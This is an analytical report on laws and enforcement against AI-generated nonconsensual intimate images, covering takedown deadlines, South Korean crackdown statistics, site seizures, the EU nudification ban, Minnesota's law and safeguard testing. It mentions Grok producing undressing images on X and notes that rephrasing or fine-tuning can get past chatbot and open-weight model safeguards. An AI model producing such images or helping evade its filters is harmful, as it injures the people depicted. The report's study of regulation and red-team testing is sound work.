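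Even without encryption, a victim can report only what she can find. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many synthetic images circulate in private groups as disappearing messages, which the victim never sees. When the images are public, she has to search for them, which is distressing and may make them more prominent or alert a partner who has put spyware on her phone.

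A platform's response to a report can add to the victim's harm. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with victims about reporting and describes the platforms' handling of it as a form of institutional betrayal. In a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, cited by Harlan and colleagues, more than half of those who reported intimate image abuse got no reply, and 41% reported content more than three times to try to get one.

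The law removes some of this work. A relative, lawyer or helpline worker can file the request if the victim authorises it, and one request should cover identical copies on the same platform. The victim still has to start again on every other platform and whenever a new version appears. Li told Hindi that the law might fix the platforms' failure but leaves this burden unchanged.

### When an image is private or easy to remake

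A removal duty does not affect images that stay on their maker's phone, and for images posted online it depends on the site's willingness to comply. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the approaching law discouraged posting on 4chan and two other sites known for sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and the largest dedicated deepfake site closed a week later. The researchers used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without these events.

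On all three sites, deepfake activity stayed at or above the predicted level, and the researchers found no evidence that the sites were removing such material. Posting on one site had begun to rise before either event, so the closure cannot explain all of the increase. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty applied, so the study shows that the prospect of the law did not deter people, but not that the duty fails. Still, sites that tolerated the material before are the least likely to answer removal requests promptly now.

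On a platform that does comply, timing matters. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, while the legal clock starts only when the platform receives the request. As an invented example, suppose that an image gets half of all its views in the first day, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. If the victim reports it after 24 hours and the platform takes the full 48, it has been online for three days:

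share of views prevented = (1/2)³ = 12.5%

If the platform acted within an hour of the report, removal would prevent about 49%. The law's 48-hour deadline is therefore long for an image that spreads quickly. The delay matters less for an old image that still turns up when an employer searches for the victim's name, because removal can spare the victim years of further exposure.

The total effect is smaller because only some views happen on platforms that comply, and victims miss many images. Suppose that 40% of views are on such platforms, that victims report half of the images there, and that reposts recover a fifth of the prevented views. In the formula, e is then half of the share of views that removal prevents:

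reduction in views = 0.40 × (0.50 × 0.125) × (1 − 0.20) = 2%

Removal within an hour would make the result about 8%. Both figures would fall towards zero if abusers posted new variants as fast as platforms removed old ones.

An abuser can make a new variant for about 31 cents on an average nudify site, and the victim then has to find it and file another request. Penalizing the accounts that post these images could shift some of the burden back to abusers. X temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright half of the 2024 test, but the Take It Down Act only requires platforms to remove the image, not to act against the person who posted it.

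## Prosecutions and site seizures in South Korea, Britain and the United States

Prosecutors can charge someone over a synthetic intimate image only if an offence covers what that person did. The person may have made the image, possessed or viewed it, shared it, or threatened to share it, and countries differ on which of these acts should be crimes. The table shows when specific offences began to cover synthetic images of adults. Sexual images of real children were already illegal in all three countries, even to possess.

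| Conduct | South Korea | England and Wales | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | June 2020 if meant for distribution; October 2024 with or without that aim | 6 February 2026 | No offence |
| Possessing or viewing | October 2024 | No offence | No offence |
| Sharing | June 2020 | 31 January 2024 | 19 May 2025 |
| Threatening to share | October 2024 | 31 January 2024 | 19 May 2025 |

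Until October 2024, South Korean prosecutors had to prove that a person who made fake nudes of someone meant to distribute them, so the maker could escape punishment by claiming they were for personal use. Moon (2025) explains in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* that an amendment removed this requirement. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or sharing the images from five years to seven, and introduced a sentence of up to three years for possessing, buying or viewing them.

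The British Parliament made creating such images an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. Someone who had Grok undress a stranger at New Year therefore did not commit it, although posting the picture in a public thread may have broken the older law against sharing such images. The offence covers anyone who intentionally creates an image that appears to show an adult in an intimate state, or asks someone else to create one, without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. Being in underwear counts as an intimate state, so the law covers some pictures that the American definition does not. Magistrates try these cases without a jury, and the maximum penalty is a short prison term and a fine. The government does not seem to have published a count of charges, and the offence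 is too new to show any effect on behaviour.

The American federal offence, created by the Take It Down Act, is narrower. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), it applies when someone publishes a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without her consent, the material is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intends or causes harm. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it breaks no federal law. Several states punish creation, but Ding and colleagues point out that these state laws do not clearly or consistently define the "creator", who could be the user, the operator of the website or the company that trained the model. A ban on possession would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely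 for possessing obscene material at home. The Court later made an exception for child pornography but has made none for fakes of adults.

### The school cases of 2024

South Korea is the best place to look for deterrence, because it widened its offences on a known date, enforced the law heavily and publishes police figures several times a year. The changes followed a scandal in August 2024 over Telegram groups in which people shared fake nudes of girls and women they knew. One group had 1,200 members, who also posted personal details such as addresses and student IDs, according to Fortune (2024). A web page listing the affected schools and universities drew three million views within days. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reports that nobody had formally verified the lists, but that about 800 students had told the authorities about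 images. On 28 August, the police began a seven-month crackdown.

| Period | Recorded deepfake cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to late November 2024 | 649 | 7.0 |
| January to October 2025 | 1,603 | 5.3 |
| January to October 2026 | 1,176 | 3.9 |

The 2023 figure comes from OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). The Phnom Penh Post counts 921 reports by 14 October 2024, 476 of them after the crackdown started, which leaves 445 from before it. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives the 649 as a total for January to November, but also gives an average of 6.98 a day since the crackdown. At that rate, 649 cases would take 93 days, so the count almost certainly began in late August.

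Reports rose from 1.85 a day to 12.66 in roughly the first month of the crackdown, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. This was probably because victims who had kept quiet came forward, and students who saw their school on a list went looking for pictures of themselves. Offending is very unlikely to have increased sevenfold in a month when people across the country were talking about arrests. Some of the offences were also old: in one Incheon case that ZUM describes, police arrested 15 people over about 270 videos that had circulated since November 2022, on channels that used the victims' names and universities.

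Reports then fell from 17.57 a day in the second week of September to 2.86 in late October (The Korea Times, 2024). This fall is equally poor evidence of deterrence, because a backlog of old cases would run out whatever offenders did, and the daily average for 2025 was almost twice the October rate.

### Did offending fall in 2026?

The decline from 2025 to 2026 deserves more attention because it covers ten months of each year. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) reports the two totals, which amount to a fall of 27%. The police credit tougher penalties and the government's wider response. In June they had gone further, saying that people now firmly understood that sexual deepfakes are a serious crime that always leads to punishment (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*).

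The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

recorded cases = offences committed × share that the police learn of

If the police learned of 10% of offences in both years, offences fell from about 16,000 to 11,800. If the share they learned of dropped to 7.3% in 2026, offences did not fall, and if it rose to 12.5%, offences fell by 41%.

The police ran more than three times as many undercover investigations into online sexual offences as in the year before, which should have uncovered more cases. But the scandal was two years old, and victims may report less once news coverage fades. A general fall in reporting looks unlikely, because the total for all online sexual offences hardly changed, at 4,413 in the 2025 crackdown year and 4,411 in the next. Deepfake cases fell by 385 while the other categories together rose by 383. Some of that shift could come from a change in how officers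 record cases that involve several offences.

The deepfake figures are also inconsistent. The police count 1,168 cases for the crackdown from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, but 1,176 for January to October alone. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the police must have used different rules or different versions of the database for the two series. Both series fell by about a quarter, which makes the decline credible even if its exact size is unreliable.

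The timing does not fit the official explanation well. Recorded cases rose in 2025, the first full year of the tougher law, and fell only in the second. Perhaps a new offence deters people only after they hear of somebody's arrest. But Telegram had also promised the Korean regulator zero tolerance of illegal deepfakes, and some groups may have moved to services that the police watch less closely.

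Better evidence of a real decline would come from a yearly survey that asked a random sample of students the same questions, including whether they had made such an image. If deterrence caused the decline, fewer students would admit to making one, fewer would know a victim, and the fall would be larger among those who knew that making one is a crime. Reports to victim services would also fall, but the share of victims who seek help would not. South Korea's support centre for victims keeps its own count, which rose from 423 reports of manipulated images in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024, according to SCMP's *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI* (2025). If the 2026 count falls as well, the police explanation will be easier to believe.

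The other available indicators don't show a decline, though they cover every kind of digital sex crime. Jung (2026) reports in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* that the centre recorded 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, the most since its records began in 2018. 장 (2026) reports in *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* that police requests to remove or block material, together with referrals of victims to support services, were 49% higher in the six months to May 2026 than a year earlier. That rise may reflect more police work rather than more abuse.

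So a real fall in 2026 seems plausible, but its size is unknown. Recorded cases were still at about eight times the 2023 rate.

### The chance of being caught

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does. Across all online sexual offences in South Korea, the arrest rate rose from 69.5% to 77.3% in the 2025 crackdown year, according to Financial News. These are high rates, but they apply only to offences the police know about. If they learn of one in ten, the chance of arrest for a single offence rose from 7.0% to 7.7%:

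0.10 × 0.695 ≈ 7.0%

0.10 × 0.773 ≈ 7.7%

Doubling the share of offences that the police learn of would raise the chance to 15%, far more than any improvement in the arrest rate could. This is a strong argument for undercover work, which can find offenders whose victims don't know that an image exists. Since June 2025, Korean police have been able to use it in cases with adult victims as well as child victims. In the latest year of the crackdown, they ran 879 undercover investigations into online sexual offences, which led to 877 arrests. The method needs limits, because an officer who poses as a customer may encourage an offence that would not otherwise have happened.

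Police also arrested 112 men who had sent one seller photographs of women they knew and bought the resulting videos. The seller, a man in his twenties, had advertised on social media from 2023 until February 2026, continuing for 16 months after the tougher law passed. A chatbot filter could not have stopped his customers, because they did not need to use a tool themselves. Most people on the 4chan board also asked others to make the images, and a law that punishes only the maker would not cover those who asked.

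In September 2026, police arrested an officer at a Seoul station who had allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that he did this for more than two years while serving in the force. 이데일리's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026) adds that prosecutors had given him a suspended prosecution for a similar offence before he joined. He almost certainly knew the law, but he may have believed that Telegram would keep him anonymous, which it did until an undercover team found him.

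Foreign companies hold much of the evidence that could identify such people. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58%, according to *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026). South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police forces exchange evidence of cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it in 2023. At the forum where police presented the figures, Cho Seung-no, a team leader in the Seoul cybercrime division, urged the government to join the convention and post liaison officers in the countries where the big platforms are based.

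### The first sentence under the Take It Down Act

The first person convicted under the American law, James Strahler, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images, as well as threats of violence to numerous victims. Investigators found over 3,000 real and AI-generated images of abuse on his devices.

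Strahler's 15-year sentence is a poor guide to what other offenders can expect. The Act allows up to two years for publishing a forgery of an adult and three for one of a child, so his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. A man who posts one fake nude of a former girlfriend and commits no other crime faces far less time in prison. News reports of "15 years for deepfakes" may still deter people who would not read the details.

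A case like this one is relatively easy to prosecute because the threats and the real images are crimes in their own right. It would be harder to prosecute someone who posted a single synthetic picture under a false name and said he meant it as a joke. Prosecutors would not have to prove that he intended harm if the picture had harmed the victim, but they would still have to show that the account was his.

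### Closing the sites that publish the images

Authorities can also act against the websites that collect these images. The largest was MrDeepFakes, which had taken in Reddit's banned users. It closed in May 2025 when a service provider withdrew, without any publicly known court order. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) links the closure to an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat. Both accounts may be right, since a provider has more reason to withdraw when journalists ask about its customers.

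Ding and colleagues describe forums on MrDeepFakes where members got technical help with models and with the collections of pictures used to train them. A popular face-swapping program also linked to the site for support. The site's closure therefore removed some of this help as well as many videos. But these communities are used to moving, and have also worked through 4chan, Telegram, Discord and other services.

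In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized two web domains belonging to a site for fake nudes of famous women, in what prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. Visitors could browse the site by tags such as "rape" and "forced". In its terms, the site asked any celebrity who complained why she felt disadvantaged when practically every other famous woman was there too.

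A domain name is an entry in a directory that tells browsers which server to contact. Under a warrant, the company that runs the directory changes the entry so that visitors see a police notice instead of the site. American authorities can do this to any address ending in .com, even if the operator lives abroad, because an American company runs the .com directory. But the files stay on the server, and whoever controls it can put them back online under a new domain name.

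An arrest makes that less likely. In this case Italian police had alerted the Americans and passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention. On 10 June French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run the site. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot, citing CyberScoop.

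Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced in September that his office had seized 12 more sites, which depicted about 1,200 people, mostly celebrities and other public figures. The office relied on a 2023 New York law and was still investigating the people who ran and used the sites. It believes this is the largest seizure of such sites in history, which may be true by number of sites, though the French police counted almost twelve times as many people on the single site closed in June. Bragg said his office could act against any website that people can open from Manhattan, which in principle covers most of the internet. In practice, it can seize the web address of an operator in a country that ignores American warrants but cannot have the operator arrested there.

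In the latest year of their crackdown, South Korean police arrested 38 suspected operators of illegal sexual sites, most of which presumably held more than deepfakes. They also froze about 3.35 billion won in advertising and other income. For roughly 70 sites, they destroyed the original videos or had foreign partners stop the service. When police can't act against a foreign site, the regulator asks Korean internet providers to block it, but people abroad can still see the material, and copies can reappear through other servers.

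No published study seems to have tracked the users or files of the sites seized in 2026. The only evidence for MrDeepFakes is indirect and comes from the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, where activity held up after the closure but may have been growing anyway. Investigators who hold a seized site's files could partly determine whether its videos and users moved elsewhere by fingerprinting the videos, searching for copies a month and a year later, and checking how many usernames reappeared.

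Closing one of these sites can help the women shown on it, even if most of the files survive elsewhere. An employer who searches for an actress's name is less likely to find a video in a private Telegram group than on a public site with a page about her. But closing celebrity archives does little for a student whose picture passed between phones and never reached a public site.

### A ban that covers every model

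A ban on making these images applies to every tool, unlike a safeguard in one company's product. In the formula for comparing controls, s is therefore 1 within the country concerned, and an offender who switches from a chatbot to an open-weight model still breaks the law. The weak term is e, the share of attempts that the ban prevents. The reduction is 27% if deterrence explains the whole 27% fall in South Korea's recorded cases, and about 7% if it explains a quarter of the fall.

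Even the lower figure would compare well with most technical measures, but achieving it would have taken a great deal of police time. A country with few cybercrime officers could pass the same law and get very little from it. The estimate also leaves out people who had never considered making such an image but might have started if it were legal, because yearly changes in recorded crime don't capture them.

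Punishing someone for an image he never shared is harder to justify than punishing distribution. One objection is that the law should not reach private fantasy, and that a fake nobody else sees is like a drawing in a locked drawer. But a realistic fake can spread in seconds, and its maker can use it as a threat. The Korean rule on viewing goes further, since it can apply to a teenager who opens a file from a friend. Enforcing any of these offences against private images also means searching people's phones, which is a reason to want evidence of sharing or buying before a search.

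People can also make images that fall just outside what the law prohibits. In August 2026, 404 Media found many pictures on X that put female public figures in more revealing clothes or altered their bodies without showing them fully nude. Few of those would count as intimate images under the Take It Down Act.

### When the offender is a child

Teenagers made up 74% of the deepfake suspects in South Korea in the first seven months of 2024 and 81% by the end of November. Their share fell to nearly 62% in the 2025 crackdown year and 59% in the next. Schoolchildren may have responded to the warnings more than adults did, but police methods also changed over the same period. The 2024 cases came largely through schools, whereas undercover officers on Telegram are more likely to meet adult sellers and buyers.

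Korean courts cannot convict a child under 14, though a family court can order supervision or other protective measures. Police had arrested 573 people over deepfakes in 2024 by late November, and 94 of them were aged 10 to 13. Older teenagers often go through the juvenile system too. Some of them have committed serious offences. Moon describes a 15-year-old who ran deepfake channels on Telegram and made 590 videos.

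Cho told the Seoul forum that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment for friends and said they had not known it was a serious offence. This seems to conflict with the police claim, two months earlier, that the message had firmly taken hold. Both statements could be partly true, because suspects have a reason to plead ignorance and the police never meet the teenagers whom the law has deterred. Speakers at the forum wanted more education about the harm because a long sentence cannot deter someone who doesn't know that it exists.

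South Korea is sending police officers into schools to teach this. It could test whether the lessons work by starting them a term earlier in randomly chosen schools than in the rest, and anonymously surveying students in both groups about what they had made, shared or seen.

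## Laws that bind the makers of the tools: the EU ban of December 2026 and its counterparts

Most criminal laws on synthetic NCII punish the person who makes or shares an image. Few bind the company behind the tool. Of the 63 American state laws covered in the Brown University study, only 5 explicitly target technology companies or developers. In 2026 the European Union added two prohibitions on such tools to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists the AI practices that are illegal throughout the EU. Both have applied since 2 December.

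The European Commission at first doubted that a ban was needed. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told four members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were sufficient. On the day the ban took effect, she said that removing content after the harm was done was "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

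### What the ban covers

The new text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. One prohibition concerns AI systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate CSAM. Both work in the same way:

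- A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A company may not supply a general system that makes such material as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.
- A user may not run any system for the purpose of making such material.

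The recitals, which explain the law but are not rules themselves, give examples of safety measures. These include cleaning the training data, training models to refuse abusive requests, filtering requests and outputs, and providing a way to report abusive images and have them removed.

The rule for users does not cover accidental nudity, and it applies only to "deployers", a term that the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate to amuse his friends is therefore probably outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply to him. The rule is better suited to people who make fake nudes as a business, such as the South Korean seller whose 112 customers the police arrested.

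The definition of intimate material is narrow too. It covers genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, along with sexually explicit activity. It leaves out cartoonish pictures, partly nude pictures that keep those areas hidden, and edits that add no exposure, such as a new background behind an existing nude. If the ban had applied in January 2026, it would not have covered much of what Grok posted on X, because bikini pictures are clearly outside the definition and pictures of people in transparent clothing are debatable.

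A service for consenting adults can remain legal, but if a system is meant for intimate images of real people, its provider must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. None of the 20 nudify sites that researchers examined in 2024 had such a method.

### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out, it is whichever is lower. Most nudify operators are probably in this group. As an invented example, a site that takes €100,000 a month would face a fine of at most:

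0.07 × 12 × €100,000 = €84,000

That is about 25 days' sales. A company just too large to count as medium-sized could face the full €35 million. An order to stop offering the service is a more serious threat to a small operator than the fine.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. The Commission's AI Office enforces it when one company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when a system is built into a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate. For systems built into large platforms, the AI Office starts its assessment with the platform's risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and X did not mention Grok in its reports.

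Victims can complain to an authority or go to court themselves, a role that the American Take It Down Act does not give them against platforms.

By 5 December, no fine or formal investigation under the ban was publicly known. The Commission first requested information from Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act. It also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before the Commission has settled its interpretation, and the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

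### A nudify site outside the EU

A site that promises to undress anyone in a photograph clearly breaks the ban. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its definition of intended purpose includes what a company claims in its advertising, so a line about consent in the terms of service would not make the site legal.

Finding the operator and collecting the money are much harder. Registration records seldom name the owner of a nudify site, and a company with no assets in the EU can ignore a fine. But EU product rules also let authorities order the removal of content from a website. If the operator does not comply, authorities can require other internet companies to restrict access to the site. This could reduce traffic even if no one knows who owns the site.

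The ban's total effect depends heavily on such measures, even if every mainstream company complies. As an invented example, suppose that companies willing to obey EU law make 30% of the synthetic NCII that people in the EU produce, that the ban leads them to stop 80% of attempts, and that 70% of the people they stop succeed on a foreign nudify site:

reduction = 0.30 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 7%

If those sites were so hard to reach that only 40% succeeded there, the reduction would be about 14%.

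EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. Some nudify operators, including defendants in San Francisco's lawsuit, seem to use Estonian companies. If such a company blocked visitors from the EU but kept its American customers, it could argue that it no longer supplied the EU market. A regulator could reply that a company running the model in Estonia is itself using it in the EU. The regulation does not clearly settle which reading is correct.

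### A chatbot whose filters sometimes fail

A general chatbot is legal if its safeguards are good enough, so its legality depends on how they fail. If a chatbot refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests to undress someone and the one failure follows no pattern, the provider can argue that the result is not "reproducible". That argument fails if a simple rephrasing gets past the safeguards nine times in ten. The recitals require providers to consider foreseeable ways around a safeguard, and a provider who hears of one and doesn't fix it also breaks the duty to correct reported misuse.

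The required level of protection is unclear. Article 5 requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the recitals accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither specifies an acceptable failure rate. The recitals also refer to the state of the art, so what a company must do depends partly on what its competitors do. A face-swap app with no nudity check would be hard to defend, because other small developers already have one. In *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss interprets the ban as covering general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards, and advises their developers to prioritise filtering training data and checking inputs and outputs.

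Vague wording can lead cautious companies to refuse lawful edits and let careless ones dispute every complaint. EDRi argues that part of the problem is that legislators rushed the bans into an unrelated package of amendments, although the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. That procedure might have produced clearer wording, but it would probably have taken longer, while nudify sites were receiving tens of millions of visitors a month.

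A fixed failure rate would not be a good substitute, because companies could tune their filters to pass the official test, and a rate considered ambitious in 2026 may be lax two years later. The Commission could make the standard clearer by publishing a test method with its final guidelines and updating it regularly. Companies would then know how a regulator would judge their safeguards, even if no score guaranteed compliance.

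### Open-weight models and likeness files

Like the marking duty, the ban mentions only systems, not models, so a developer who publishes only the weights of a base model can argue that the ban does not apply. That argument is weaker for a package that makes pictures as soon as the user opens it. An open-source licence is no defence, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. The recitals also mention open-source releases when discussing which corrections are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

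The phrase "significant technical modification" is just as important. The first version of Stable Diffusion could make nude pictures once the user had removed a separate filter, a change that hardly seems significant. Many people who make sexual videos with Wan load an add-on that somebody else trained. Training the add-on takes skill, but loading it takes moments. The regulation leaves open whether the training counts as part of the modification. Wan's developer has a good defence if it does, but a much weaker one if only the user's own effort counts.

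The main worry for open development is the burden of compliance. In April 2026, before the final text, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. A university laboratory cannot test every add-on that strangers may build for its model, or monitor the copies on their computers.

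The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system. According to the recitals, corrections should take account of how the developer released the system. But a developer still has to consider foreseeable misuse. A small laboratory might comply by filtering its training data, testing the model before release and improving the next version. Since fine-tuning can undo most safeguards in open-weight models, the laboratory could meet its legal duty without preventing much abuse.

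It is also unclear whether the ban covers the developer of a model released in 2022 that people still use, because the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time. Anyone who now builds a nudify website on such a model is supplying a new system, so the ban covers them even if it does not cover the model's developer.

The ban probably does not cover a person who publishes a LoRA file of an actress's likeness. The file adds to a model but is not a complete system, and it need not contain anything sexual. A hobbyist who gives the file away may also fall outside the Act's definition of supplying the market, which requires commercial activity. An add-on made specifically to undress people has a more obvious purpose, but it is still only part of a system.

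Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 fits likeness files better. Written mainly to protect musicians from voice cloning, it allows lawsuits against people who distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The actress would not have to show that anyone had used the file for pornography. The Act would seldom cover a general image generator, whose primary purpose is something else. In 2025 Tennessee also made it a felony to possess or distribute software designed specifically to make AI-generated CSAM.

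### Minnesota's ban and free speech

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, is simpler than the EU ban and in some ways stricter. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the photograph does not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. The entries on consent and the inner thigh follow Masnick's reading of the law.

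| | EU ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | Illegal if they lack reasonable safeguards | Illegal if they allow users to nudify a photograph |
| Consent of the person shown | Makes the image lawful | Makes no difference |
| Body parts | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts | Also includes the inner thigh |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 per violation |
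| Latest known status | In force since 2 December 2026 | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and prohibits too much lawful expression. On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as concluding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, given its interest in protecting the public from sexualised images.

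Frank did not assess whether xAI was likely to win its free speech argument. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. The law's constitutionality remains undecided.

American courts usually uphold a restriction on the content of speech only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Protecting people from fake nudes is a strong reason for a law. Minnesota says its law is narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). That claim is hard to accept if Masnick is right that the law applies even when the person shown has consented. EU legislators defended their own ban as proportionate partly because it exempts images made with consent. The same exemption would make Minnesota's law easier to defend, although the law would still have to pass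 the demanding American test.

xAI also says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them. If the protections work that well, Minnesota's law would seldom affect the company, but even rare failures could be expensive. As an invented example, suppose that users make a million attempts a year to undress someone and that a service blocks 99.99% of them. If a court counted each remaining image as a violation, the penalties could reach:

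1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $50 million

The EU ban is fairer to a careful company because compliance depends on the safeguards as a whole. Minnesota's penalty gives the company a reason to prevent even the last hundred images. It could also lead the company to refuse all edits of people in swimwear, or to stop offering photo editing in the state.

### Britain's supply offence

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. When ministers announced the offence, they said it would target tools designed to create intimate images without consent, a description that fits nudify websites and apps. At least one heavily used service has a company registered in England, which may give British police an initial lead.

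An offence of this kind is harder to apply to a general chatbot with poor filters, because nobody designed it to undress people. The EU ban covers such a chatbot through its rule on missing safeguards. Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap here, as Ofcom found with Grok's standalone app. If the new offence is as narrow as ministers have described it, a careless supplier could still avoid it by advertising its tool as a general photo editor.

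### Proving that a safeguard works

The EU recitals require safety measures that "demonstrably" prevent or reduce abuse, so a company needs evidence. For images of adults, testers can use photographs of people who have consented or pictures of invented people. Suppose that a service blocks all of 300 independent test requests. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a service with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty:

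0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

Running the same test for CSAM could be a crime, because every failure produces an illegal image. If the true failure rate were 1%, those 30,000 requests would produce about 300 illegal images. A company could avoid this by switching off the image generator and recording only which requests the chatbot refuses. But that would not show whether the output filter works, or what the model can produce if someone removes the filters.

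The EU ban has an exception for CSAM where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning a lawful reason for otherwise criminal conduct. The recitals include in this exception red-teaming done to check compliance with the ban, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Because the exception depends on national law, a company could lawfully run a test in one member state and commit a crime by running it in another.

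Britain addressed the problem in the same Act that created its supply offence. Under a plan the government announced in November 2025, ministers can authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Testers can look for failures before a model is released. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory, since a company that expects bad results has little reason to volunteer.

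Long-standing American federal law offers much less protection. It gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three CSAM images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence does not cover production, and a systematic test could exceed the limit within minutes. A developer who relied on this defence alone would have to use indirect tests, such as the one by Creţu and colleagues, which substituted a child wearing glasses for abuse material.
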